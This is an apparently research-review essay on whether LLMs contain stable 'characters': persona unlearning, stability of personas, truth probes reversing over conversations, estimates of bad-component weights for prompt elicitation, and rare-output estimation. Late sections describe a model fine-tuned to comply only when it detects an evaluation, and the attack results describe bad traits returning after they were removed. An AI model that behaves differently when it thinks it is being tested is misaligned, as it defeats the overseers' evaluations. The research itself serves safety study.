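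*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) defends the character account. In its experiments, training on explicit characters caused stronger and more transferable misalignment than training on incorrect answers. This shows that a model can learn a bad character and apply it widely, but not that it does so when it is trained only on incorrect answers. The paper also describes its evidence from persona vectors as correlational.

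A more direct test would be to pre-train a model on data without villains and then train it on insecure code. If bad behavior no longer spread, that would support the character account. If it spread as before, general misbehavior would seem easy to learn even without villains to imitate. Vetter and colleagues say that such an experiment was beyond their computing budget. Both accounts could also be right, since a general bad direction might be easy to learn because pre-training had already built it from villains.

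### Deleting a character

If a bad character is a component with weight w after some prompt, deleting it replaces wP₋ + (1 − w)P₊ with P₊. The difference between the two is

w(P₋ − P₊),

so no reply's probability changes by more than w. On a mathematics question, where an evil or rude character should have almost no weight, a clean deletion would leave the model practically unchanged.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Persona Unlearning*, tried to delete five characters from six post-trained models. The characters were sycophantic, hallucinating, impolite, apathetic and evil assistants, and each had a desirable counterpart, such as a courteous assistant for the impolite one. The researchers first tried existing methods for making models forget particular texts. One made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model much less likely to reproduce its earlier impolite answers, but the model wrote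 new impolite ones, so the character evidently consisted of more than those texts. Another method damaged the model so badly that a judge could assess only 19 of its 250 replies.

Their own method, PACE, changes the model's weights using 400 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair ask the same question, but one includes an instruction to act as the bad character and the other an instruction to act as its counterpart. For each pair, PACE minimizes

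max(v · hₜ − v · h꜀ + m, 0) + λ(1 − cos θ).

Here v is the persona vector scaled to length one, hₜ is the edited model's activations after the bad instruction and a question, just before it answers, and h꜀ is the original model's activations after the good instruction and the same question. The first term lowers the component of hₜ along v until it is at least m below that of h꜀. θ is the angle between what remains of hₜ and h꜀ after removing their components along v. The second term, weighted by λ, brings the rest of hₜ into line with the rest of h꜀.

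PACE therefore trains the model to respond to an instruction to be rude much as it would to one to be polite. This is closer to redirecting the rude character than to deleting it. The main tests cover only instructions to adopt the character toward a user, so they don't show whether the model could still write a rude character in a story.

The table gives the results for the Llama model. A forgetting score of 100 means the judge saw no trace of the character even when the model was instructed to show it. General ability is the average score on four standard tests.

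| Character | Forgetting score before | Forgetting score after | Worst of five attacks | Change in counterpart | Change in general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 3.6 | 100 | 75.5 | −0.8 | −2.9 |
| Hallucinating | 13.1 | 93.6 | 70.5 | −0.8 | −4.8 |
| Impolite | 3.7 | 100 | 100 | −1.0 | −4.9 |
| Apathetic | 41.2 | 100 | 99.0 | −2.2 | −4.4 |
| Evil | 64.1 | 100 | 91.5 | −0.1 | −2.6 |

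In the other five models, forgetting scores after editing ranged from 52.8, for the sycophantic character in Gemma 4 31B, to 100. The counterparts survived well, but the losses in general ability were too large for a clean deletion. In the worst case, removing the apathetic character from Gemma 4 31B lowered its average test score by 12.8 points. Deleting a component could cause a loss this large only if the component had an average weight of at least 12.8% on the test questions. The edit must have changed the rest of the model too. A more precise method might do less damage, so the losses don't prove that the characters are inseparable.

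Li, Shi and colleagues say that unlearning should also preserve unrelated personas, but they measure only whether it preserves the counterpart, the quality of replies and general ability. They could test whether removing one bad trait also removes others by giving each of the five edited Llama models the instructions for the other four characters. If removing the evil character also made the model less willing to be rude, the two would share some internal mechanisms. They would be at least partly separate if the model was still rude when instructed to be.

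Sycophancy and hallucination partly returned under the attacks in the table, but impoliteness did not. In these attacks, another language model wrote five successive wrappers around each of 50 questions, seeing the replies as it went, and the researchers counted the strongest appearance of the character. Impoliteness also did not return when the researchers translated the prompts into four other languages, and none of the five characters returned strongly over five-turn conversations. Li, Shi and colleagues leave the effect of further training to future work. This omission matters most for models with public weights, because anyone who downloads one can retrain it.

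## Do characters stay the same across contexts?

Deleting or suppressing a bad character is useful only if the same character would otherwise appear in later conversations. In a mixture, the text so far changes the components' weights by Bayes' rule and determines each component's distribution over the next sentence. It can't change a component's rule for responding to text, which is the conditional distribution Pₖ(next sentence | text so far).

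Even under this requirement, a component may be rude about politics and kind about recipes, provided it follows the same rule every time. A fixed component therefore may not be a stable character, and components with no further restrictions could reproduce any behavior. The claim becomes testable only if the components must also have stable traits. If the two writers have stable traits, every weighting of them gives a chance between 2% and 80% that the next sentence is rude. If a change of topic raised that chance to 95%, a shift in the weights could not explain it, so at least one writer must have responded to the topic.

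Researchers have tested two kinds of stability. A character's behavior is stable if it shows the same traits across topics and wordings, and its representation is stable if a direction in the activations keeps the same meaning across them. A model could have one kind without the other, for instance by being consistently rude while representing rudeness differently in each setting.

### Questionnaires in 250 orders

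In *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) gave personality questionnaires to 25 open models. Each model rated from 1 to 5 how well 71 statements described it. The researchers repeated this with the statements in 250 different orders, keeping the earlier questions and answers in the context. Even in models with over 400 billion parameters, the ratings of a statement had a standard deviation above 0.3.

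Tosato and colleagues suggest that current models may lack the architecture for consistent behavior, which is a strong conclusion to draw from modest variation in ratings. A rating that is 4 in nine-tenths of the orders and 5 in the rest has a standard deviation of 0.3. The researchers also recorded only the model's most likely rating each time, so if 4 and 5 are almost equally likely, a tiny change in their probabilities can move the recorded rating by a whole point.

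In the four largest models in that test, rewording the statements caused more variation in the ratings than reordering them. Letting models reason before answering usually increased the variation too. Rewriting the statements to suit a language model, for example by replacing "Is depressed, blue" with "Focuses on negative aspects", didn't reduce it.

Conversation history made the four models with at least 50 billion parameters more consistent and the 19 smaller ones less consistent. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues found that history made seven models more consistent. If a model is an exact mixture, then with ordinary sampling its own earlier answers should make the answers within one conversation agree, but the spread across conversations should stay the same. For example, the two writers' second sentence is rude 9.8% of the time, just like their first. The experiment recorded only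 the most likely rating, which hides this spread, so it can't check the prediction.

Some personas were steadier than others. Ratings varied less when the model played a Buddhist monk and more when it played a person with schizophrenia. Disorganized speech is a diagnostic criterion for schizophrenia, so part of that inconsistency may come from the model portraying the character accurately.

*Stick to your Role!* (2024) tested whether characters keep their values when the topic changes. Models played a set of characters in conversations on different topics, and the test was whether the characters kept their relative order on each value. Every model was less stable than people are, though those models are now old. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) tested four open models with 41 personas on multiple-choice questions and found that the larger models were less unstable.

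A character can also be steady across conversations but drift within one. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), 30% of the questionnaire items, counted separately for each test condition, got the same score in all 50 runs. But over a neutral dialogue of nine exchanges, the simulated patients' symptom scores rose in four of five models. The dialogue gave the patients no reason to get worse, so the drift is evidence that the characters don't have a fixed level of symptoms.

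### Describing a trait and acting on it

Ratings show how a model describes itself, which may differ from how it behaves. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in 12 post-trained models. The models filled in questionnaires and then did tasks adapted from psychology. One task was a card game that measures risk-taking, and another measured sycophancy by checking whether the model changed its answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagreed.

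Only about 24% of the links between a self-reported trait and a behavior were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the direction that research on people predicts, compared with 50% expected by chance. The largest Qwen model was the only one clearly above chance, with 82% of its links in the expected direction.

The correlations are weaker evidence against stable characters than they seem, because a mixture draws a character separately for each conversation. If the rude writer admitted to being rude as often as it was rude, an admission would raise the chance that the next sentence is rude to 66%, just as an insult does, but it would not help predict rudeness in a separate conversation. Han and colleagues appear to have run the questionnaires and the tasks separately, so even a perfect mixture could have failed their test. Running both in the same conversation would be a fairer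 test.

Their experiment with persona prompts doesn't have this problem, because the same prompt precedes both the questionnaire and the task. Telling models to be agreeable made them describe themselves as much more agreeable, but it had little or no effect on sycophancy. Telling them to have self-control changed their self-descriptions but not their risk-taking. The prompts evidently brought out a character that differs more in how it describes itself than in how it acts. Still, an agreeable person need not be a sycophant, and post-trained models already rate themselves as more agreeable than base models do, which leaves less room for change.

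*Stable Personas* (2026) found a similar gap in longer conversations. Between the 6th and 18th turns, the models' self-descriptions hardly changed, but observers rated the most intense personas as less pronounced.

### Persona effects in new settings

*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer measure of behavior. The researchers asked models to choose between two answers and recorded how far the log-odds between the answers moved when one fact about the persona changed, such as its tolerance for risk. They tested 57 attributes on three kinds of question (opinions, decisions and social judgments), using seven pairs of base and post-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

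For each attribute and kind of question, they fitted a multiplier relating the effect before post-training to the effect after it, using 181 questions, and then tested the multipliers on 45 new ones. If post-training simply made models more responsive to personas, one multiplier would be enough. In OLMo-3, using separate multipliers instead of one reduced the squared prediction error by an amount equal to 3.1% of the total squared size of the effects. Post-training strengthened the effect in 157 of that model's 171 combinations of attribute and kind of question, but it weakened the effect of gender in all three kinds of question. The improvement from separate multipliers was also reliable in Qwen2.5, at 1.3%, but not in the other five pairs.

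Zhou and colleagues write that persona effects can be "predictable without being portable". Their multipliers carried over to new questions better than to new wordings. When they reworded the prompts, fitting new multipliers worked better than rescaling the old ones in all six pairs they tested. Changing only the examples in the prompt had a smaller effect, and the old pattern still improved predictions in four pairs. The pattern also often held when the country changed.

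Similarity between the old and new sets of multipliers was a poor guide. Their correlations were 0.97 to 0.99, mostly because of their shared average. After the researchers subtracted that average, the correlations fell to between 0.15 and 0.63.

The largest change came from adding other information about the persona. In base models, a trait inserted into a full profile had only 2% to 10% of the effect it had alone. A mixture of writers with stable traits can produce the same result. In the two-writer example, one insult with no earlier text raises the chance that the next sentence is rude from 9.8% to 66%. After five polite sentences, the same insult raises it only from 2.0% to 2.1%, because it is already clear which writer produced the text. In log-odds, the insult keeps about 2% of its effect. Prompt length or the position of the inserted sentence could also explain the shrinkage, and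 the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

These results give little support for the idea that a single description of a model's character could predict its behavior across contexts. The models could still have fixed components that respond differently to each wording. The questions also offered only two answers, and larger models may behave differently.

### A direction that reverses

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B, a post-trained model from Google, yes/no questions with known answers. They appended "Yes" to one copy of each question and "No" to another, and recorded the activations at that word. They then used logistic regression to find a direction in those activations that separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

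Their first direction failed an easy test. When they told the model it was "opposite day" and included two examples of reversed answers, the incorrect answers lay further toward the "factual" end. The direction may have tracked the answer the prompt called for, which is normally the true one. The researchers therefore added opposite-day questions to the training data, so the new direction had to separate true from false answers whether or not the prompt called for the truth.

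They then replayed two conversations that other models had written, as if Gemma had taken part. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. General facts stayed in place along the new direction, but answers to questions about the conversation's subject reversed. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way.

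| Subject of the questions | Correct with no conversation | Correct after consciousness conversation | Correct after chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The reversal also occurred when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the representations shifted back and forth as the speaker changed. Stories had a much weaker effect. After Gemma had supposedly written a story about a civilization inside the sun, the representations of questions on that subject barely changed.

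Lampinen and colleagues also tried steering with a different direction, taken just before the answer. In an empty context, it pushed the model toward "Yes". After the chakras conversation, it made "No" more likely on questions about chakras, though in the consciousness conversation it still pushed toward "Yes". A developer who tested the direction only on short prompts could therefore make a model's answers worse by using it later in a conversation.

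The study covers few conversations. The researchers measured the main direction after the answer, so they couldn't test whether it causes the answer. The reversal was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter version.

### Misread direction or different character?

One possible explanation is that the direction tracks what a speaker in this conversation would affirm, rather than a fixed trait. What the speaker would affirm matches the truth in ordinary questions but not in a mystical role-play. The opposite-day examples rule out only one kind of mismatch. According to *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026), other researchers have argued that models represent truth along many directions, some general and some specific to a subject. If so, a direction fitted on science questions might be the wrong one for chakras.

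*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how misleading such a direction can be. A prompt gave models a secret value of 0 or 1 and told them to report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A classifier fitted only on conversations with allies ranked the true values in conversations with rivals almost perfectly backwards, scoring 0.006 where chance is 0.5. A classifier fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. The activations therefore still encoded the true value, though perhaps only as a copy of the value in the prompt.

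The other explanation is that weight has moved to a character who treats different things as true. Someone who believes in chakras can still know that sound doesn't travel through a vacuum, so it makes sense that the model's knowledge of general facts didn't change.

The two explanations make different predictions. If the direction is misread, a classifier fitted on many kinds of role-play should still find the true answers after the chakras conversation. The reversal should also appear whenever the expected answer changes, even without a new character. If a new character has taken over, the reversal should spread to that character's other beliefs, such as astrology, even if nobody has mentioned them. It should also be hard to undo, because a long conversation contains a lot of evidence about who is speaking.

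The results so far tend to suggest that the direction was misread. One more exchange, in which the user asked for a review and the model criticized its earlier replies, moved the chakra answers much of the way back. The swings in the scripted argument were even faster. A mixture over whole texts can explain these swings without a shift in weight, because a single component can contain both debaters. *Not One Belief* (2026) also cites a study by Sarkar and colleagues in which a dialogue partner's assertion, which is hardly a change in the model's own character, shifted the model's representation of whether a claim was true.

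*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested the character explanation more directly. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures and measured its representation of the truth of claims those figures would have accepted but that are now known to be false, such as Darwin's belief in a luminiferous aether. On their scale, false statements average 0 and true ones 1. Prompts and examples changed what the model said but barely changed its representation of truth. Training it on 300 in-character answers per figure moved the claims by only 0.05 on the scale.

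The model also gave up these claims easily. When a user replied that many experts disagree, the model trained on in-character answers defended the claims only 14% of the time, and it often retracted them while still speaking as the character. This looks more like role-play than a component that holds Darwin's beliefs.

Deeper training had larger effects. Training a model on a written description of a character and on its reflections about itself moved the claims by 0.12, and the model defended them 62% of the time. Emergent misalignment moved false statements about historical atrocities by 0.28. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the classifiers may respond to how plausible a statement sounds instead of whether the model treats it as true.

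So a model can adopt a character without changing what it represents as true, and adopting a character is not enough to explain the reversal in Gemma. But the two studies used different models, conversations and classifiers. Testing the historical figures on Gemma with both kinds of classifier would show which difference matters.

### Staying bad after every prompt

The elicitation theorem assumes that the ill-behaved component scores γ or lower on average after every prompt. Good behavior after some prompt doesn't refute this, because the prompt may have shifted weight to the well-behaved component. To test the assumption, a researcher needs a prompt that changes the subject but gives little evidence about who is speaking.

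The chakras conversation followed by a science question comes close. Score a correct answer +1 and an incorrect one −1. Gemma then averages −1 on chakras and +0.9 on general facts. Suppose that an ill-behaved component with γ = −0.5 has 90% of the weight at the end of the conversation. By assumption, it still averages −0.5 or lower on the science question, so the whole model can average +0.9 only if the component's weight has dropped to at most

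(1 − 0.9)/(1 + 0.5) ≈ 6.7%.

To cut the component's odds from 9:1 to 1:14, the question alone would have to be 126 times more probable under the well-behaved component. That is hard to believe of a question about whether sound travels through a vacuum. More likely, the same character is wrong about chakras and right about physics, in which case the assumption fails for it.

Emergent misalignment produces broader bad behavior, but that behavior is also uneven. In the three misaligned models that Sturgeon and colleagues tested, between 6% and 12.6% of answers to open-ended questions were misaligned. False statements on neutral subjects hardly moved toward the true end of the scale. When challenged, the Llama version defended its false claims 56% of the time. Defending them shows persistence, but the theorem requires bad behavior after any prompt, including one written to elicit the character's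 best behavior.

The assumption could still hold for a narrower component, made up only of texts that are wrong about both physics and chakras. Such a component would be rarer, and these experiments don't show that it has a positive weight at every text length. For the characters that researchers have prompted or trained, the evidence is against a γ that holds everywhere.

Elicitation can still succeed. After the chakras conversation, Gemma answered every chakra question incorrectly, and a theorem that required bad behavior only after a well-chosen text could still cover this case.

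## Can a component's weight and distance be measured?

Even if a theorem required bad behavior only after a well-chosen text, calculating a prompt length from it would require values for α and β. Wolf and colleagues estimated both for Meta's Llama 2 models with 13 billion parameters. To stand in for the ill-behaved component, they fine-tuned models on several hundred statements expressing one unwanted behavior, such as being disagreeable.

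### The distance to a fine-tuned copy

To estimate β, the researchers used the chat version of Llama 2 as P₊ and a fine-tuned copy of it as P₋. The copy wrote prompts of various lengths. After each prompt, they sampled 64 continuations of eight tokens from the copy. They divided each continuation's probability under the copy by its probability under the chat model, took the logarithm, and averaged these log-ratios. For agreeableness, the average stayed between about 20 and 30 nats, so they put β near 20 and the upper distance near 30. The variance of the log-ratio for whole texts grew by at most about 50 per sentence. For anti-immigration views, β was roughly half as large.

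A distance of 20 nats over eight tokens is very large. On average, the chat model gives each token about a twelfth of the probability that the copy gives it. Some of this distance may have nothing to do with being disagreeable. The copy learned to write short declarations one after another, which a chat model rarely does, so training it on similar statements about gardening might also have produced a large distance.

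Wolf and colleagues repeated the measurement with a neutral passage at the start of the prompt. The distance was smaller over the neutral text and returned to about 20 nats after a negative sentence. This suggests that the prompt's content matters, but the negative sentence also resembles the copy's training data in other ways. A better comparison would use two copies, one trained on good statements and one on bad statements in the same format. Wolf and colleagues had made such pairs from older LLaMA models, and the pairs usually classified statements as good or bad with over 95% accuracy. But they calculated the published β by comparing the bad copy with the unmodified chat model.

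### Reading the weight from a falling curve

To estimate α, Wolf and colleagues used the chat model as the whole mixture P instead of as P₊. If P contains P₋, its predictions should approach those of P₋ as the prompt from P₋ gets longer. For a prompt of |s| sentences, they derive the bound

KL( P₋(· | s) ‖ P(· | s) ) < log(1 + e^(log(1/α) − β|s|)).

For short prompts, the right-hand side is nearly a straight line that starts at log 1/α and falls by β per sentence. They fitted a line to the measured divergence over the first three sentences, then took log 1/α from its starting height and β from its slope. Their estimates of log 1/α ranged from 18 to 30 across behaviors. For agreeableness, log 1/α was about three times β, so the line reached zero after about three sentences.

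They caution that the bound may not be tight, and in an exact mixture it can be very loose. As in the pirate example, the model's total extra surprise at text from P₋ can't exceed log 1/α, and neither can the sum of the divergences from P₋ to P over all sentences. The table shows the earlier example with α = e⁻²⁰, assuming every sentence from P₋ supplies exactly 5 nats of evidence.

| Sentences in the prompt | Divergence from P₋ to P, in nats | Upper bound, in nats |
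|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 15.0 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The divergence stays at 5 nats until P₋ has gained substantial weight, then drops sharply. The height of the flat part gives β, and the sum of the column gives log 1/α. A line fitted to the first three values would start at 5 and hardly fall, which would wrongly give α = e⁻⁵ and β near zero.

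By the same rule, the starting height of a steadily falling curve overstates the component's weight. Suppose the divergence starts at 24 nats and falls by 8 per sentence, which matches the reported ratio of three. The values 24, 16 and 8 sum to 48, so log 1/α must be at least 48. The true weight is therefore at least 26 billion times smaller than the e⁻²⁴ read from the starting height.

Wolf and colleagues prove that the divergence with no prompt equals log 1/α if no sentence is possible under both components. But in that case a single sentence from P₋ would rule out P₊, and the divergence would drop to zero at once rather than decline over three sentences. The decline more likely happens because the chat model gradually picks up the format and tone of the prompt.

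Fitting a line can also produce a weight and a distance for a model with no such component. For example, the moody writer's chance of rudeness depends only on the latest sentence. If the stand-in is rude in 80% of sentences, the divergence from the stand-in to the moody writer is 1.38 nats with no prompt and 0.47 after one sentence. A line through these points gives α = 25% and β = 0.91, although the moody writer is a single component.

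### Two stand-ins for one behavior

The two experiments used different stand-ins. To measure β, Wolf and colleagues trained the copy on statements separated by line breaks, because the chat model resisted prompts in that format, so it could serve as P₊. To measure α, they separated the statements with the markers that open and close a user's turn, and those prompts made the chat model misbehave. The format evidently determined whether the distance persisted or vanished.

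The estimates of β differ too. If log 1/α is between 18 and 30 and equals three times β, then β is between 6 and 10, not 20. If the line-break stand-in were a component of the chat model, 20 nats per sentence would add up to 60 after three sentences, so its weight could be at most e⁻⁶⁰. Longer texts would lower that limit further.

The fitted β for the pretrained model was 1 to 2, about a fifth of the chat model's. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that post-training makes bad behavior rarer but more distinguishable, and therefore easier to bring out with a prompt. Arora and colleagues, who fitted learning curves instead, found no such increase. The comparison between the pretrained and chat models also mixes formats, because the pretrained model's stand-in used line breaks. Post-trained models also write a narrower range of text than base models, so they may give a low probability to any unusual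 text, including harmless text.

The best evidence for the estimates is that they roughly predicted behavior. Wolf and colleagues sampled 32 replies after each sentence of ten prompts and classified each reply by its first sentence. The chat model turned disagreeable at about the predicted prompt length. Its replies fell into two kinds, some bad and some attempts to avoid the behavior, as a mixture would produce. The agreement on length is less informative, because once the chat model's predictions match the stand-in's, its replies must be about as bad as the stand-in's.

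### Estimating rare outputs

Sampling from the model requires no assumption about components, but it takes many samples. An event with probability e⁻²⁰ appears on average once in 485 million samples. Over the reported range of log 1/α, the average number of samples needed to see the event once goes from 66 million to about 11 trillion.

More common failures do appear with repeated sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five post-trained models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always produced the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. A judge model scored the answers, and its errors add up over so many samples. If it wrongly flagged one in 5,000 harmless answers, it would flag at least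 one answer for 86% of requests even if every answer was harmless.

Importance sampling reduces the number of samples needed to estimate a rare event's probability. The tester samples from a second distribution, q, under which the event is common, and counts each occurrence as p/q, where p is the original model's probability for that text and q is the second distribution's. If an event has a probability of one in a million under p and one in ten under q, each occurrence counts as about 1/100,000. Angell and colleagues obtained q by steering the model away from refusing, and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling.

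Using a stand-in, q, is legitimate here because a poor choice makes the estimate noisier without changing its expected value, as long as q can produce every relevant text. But with the fitted line, a different stand-in gives a different result.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied much rarer events in transformers with one to four layers. They asked how often a random input makes a chosen token the model's top prediction, and picked tokens for which this probability was between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They measured the probabilities by running the models on about 4.3 billion inputs, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

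Importance sampling was the most accurate method, but it has to find inputs that trigger the output. Wu and Hilton also tried a method that doesn't need such inputs. It splits each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs, so n recorded activations yield n² artificial ones. This method was more accurate than direct sampling.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that uncorrelated parts may not be independent, and found that recombining them tends to overestimate the probability of the rarest events. Importance sampling tends to underestimate it, often returning zero when its search fails. Wu and Hilton corrected for zeros with a fit that requires the true probabilities, which a tester of a real model wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu instead estimate the probability through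 intermediate levels, each moderately likely given the one before. Nine levels with a probability of one in ten each would reach 10⁻⁹. Their method depends on how well a fitted distribution describes the model's activations, and it wasn't the best under every scoring rule.

Both papers vary the input and keep the output deterministic. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) instead fix the prompt and estimate how often random sampling produces a rare text. They obtain q by adjusting the model's parameters to make the event more likely. They tested more than 300 events, some as rare as 10⁻⁹, on GPT-2 Small and a Gemma-2 model with 2.6 billion parameters, and compared the estimates with independent reference values. For events rarer than 10⁻⁷ in GPT-2, 128 samples after training typically gave an estimate within a factor of 16 in 95% of runs.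 *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) proposes a method that needs no training and shifts the sampling budget between partial texts as the model generates them.

In small models, the probability of an event can therefore be estimated even when it is as low as e⁻²⁰, about 2 × 10⁻⁹, at least if a program can easily recognize the event. Recognizing a manipulative character would be much harder.

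### Forecasting from smaller tests

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small set of queries to a large deployment. For each query, they measure the probability p that the model's reply shows the behavior. In their data, −log p for the query with the highest p tends to fall as a power of the number of queries.

Suppose the worst of 100 queries has p = 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁶. The tenfold increase in queries shrank the exponent by a quarter, from −8 to −6. At the same rate, the exponent should be −4.5 for the worst of 10,000 queries and −3.375 for the worst of 100,000, which is a probability of about one in 2,400.

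In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the researchers used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result from 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The method assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. The elicitation theorem is about prompts written deliberately to bring out a bad character, which violate this assumption.

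### Why a rate is not a weight

Even a perfect estimate of how often a model misbehaves would not reveal α. If the two components misbehave in a share r₋ and r₊ of first sentences, the overall rate is

αr₋ + (1 − α)r₊.

If a model misbehaves in one in a million texts, it could have a component with a weight of one in a million that always misbehaves. It could also have a component with a weight of one in a thousand that misbehaves in one in a thousand texts, or it could be memoryless and have no bad component for a prompt to bring out.

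The overall rate of bad sentences limits how large a component's weight α can be. If every sentence scores −1 or +1, an ill-behaved component in Wolf and colleagues' sense must produce bad sentences more than half the time, so if the overall rate is one in a million, α must be below two in a million. But the rate sets no lower limit, so it can't show that α is greater than zero, as the theorem requires.

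Most testers also measure rates after a prompt, when the weight has already changed. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the rate of harmful replies by several orders of magnitude. α is the weight before any prompt, so it can't depend on the wording. To infer α from such a rate, a tester would need to know how probable each wording is under the bad component and how that component responds to it.

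### Models that recognize a test

Some components can't be detected by any test of behavior. Suppose P₋ and P₊ give the same probability to every text that can occur in a test. Then

αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊ = P₊

for all of those texts, whatever the value of α. A tester who knew the model's probabilities exactly, but only on test texts, would learn nothing about the weight. More samples would not help.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a general result of this kind. If a model's behavior can depend on cues that it is being evaluated, a finite set of behavioral tests can only narrow it down to a class of models that behave alike in those tests. That dependence could come from a deliberate strategy or from overfitting to the style of test questions. Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B to comply when the prompt explicitly signaled an evaluation and to behave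 differently when the signal was only implicit. This example shows that such a model is possible, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces one.

Developers can make tests harder to recognize by having a new model continue real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) does this but acknowledges that past conversations may not represent future use and that detecting strategic behavior often depends on the model revealing its intent in its reasoning. Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the rate of catastrophic outputs over a distribution broad enough to include every input the model might receive in use. That distribution would include the inputs on which a deceptive model misbehaves, but their experiments cover only single-token outputs.

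### What a valid measurement would need

Researchers should fix the stand-in, its training format and the sampling settings before they see which prompts change the model's behavior. They could then check whether the log-ratio of the stand-in's probability to the model's exceeds log 1/α for any whole text, where α is the proposed weight. One text above the limit would refute that weight, and an average log-ratio that kept growing would show that the stand-in is not a component at any weight. A stand-in that failed might still resemble a real component, but its measurements could not be used in the theorem.

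The estimates should also predict results in contexts not used in the fit. With log 1/α = 24 and 8 nats of evidence per sentence, the bad component should have a weight of 0.03% after two sentences, 50% after three and 99.97% after four. The same values should hold when the statements are about another subject or in another format, once the researchers adjust for how much evidence the new sentences carry.

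Finally, the procedure needs a control model known to lack the component. Researchers could train three small networks, one on text from the two writers, one on text from the memoryless writer and one on text from the moody writer. In each case, 9.8% of first sentences are rude. Only the first network's text includes the rude writer's, so a method that reported a rude component in all three networks would not be measuring components. With the rude writer as the stand-in, the average log-ratio over ten sentences should be at most 2.3 nats for the first network, because the rude writer's weight is 0.1. It should be about 13.8 nats for the memoryless network and 5.6 for the moody one.
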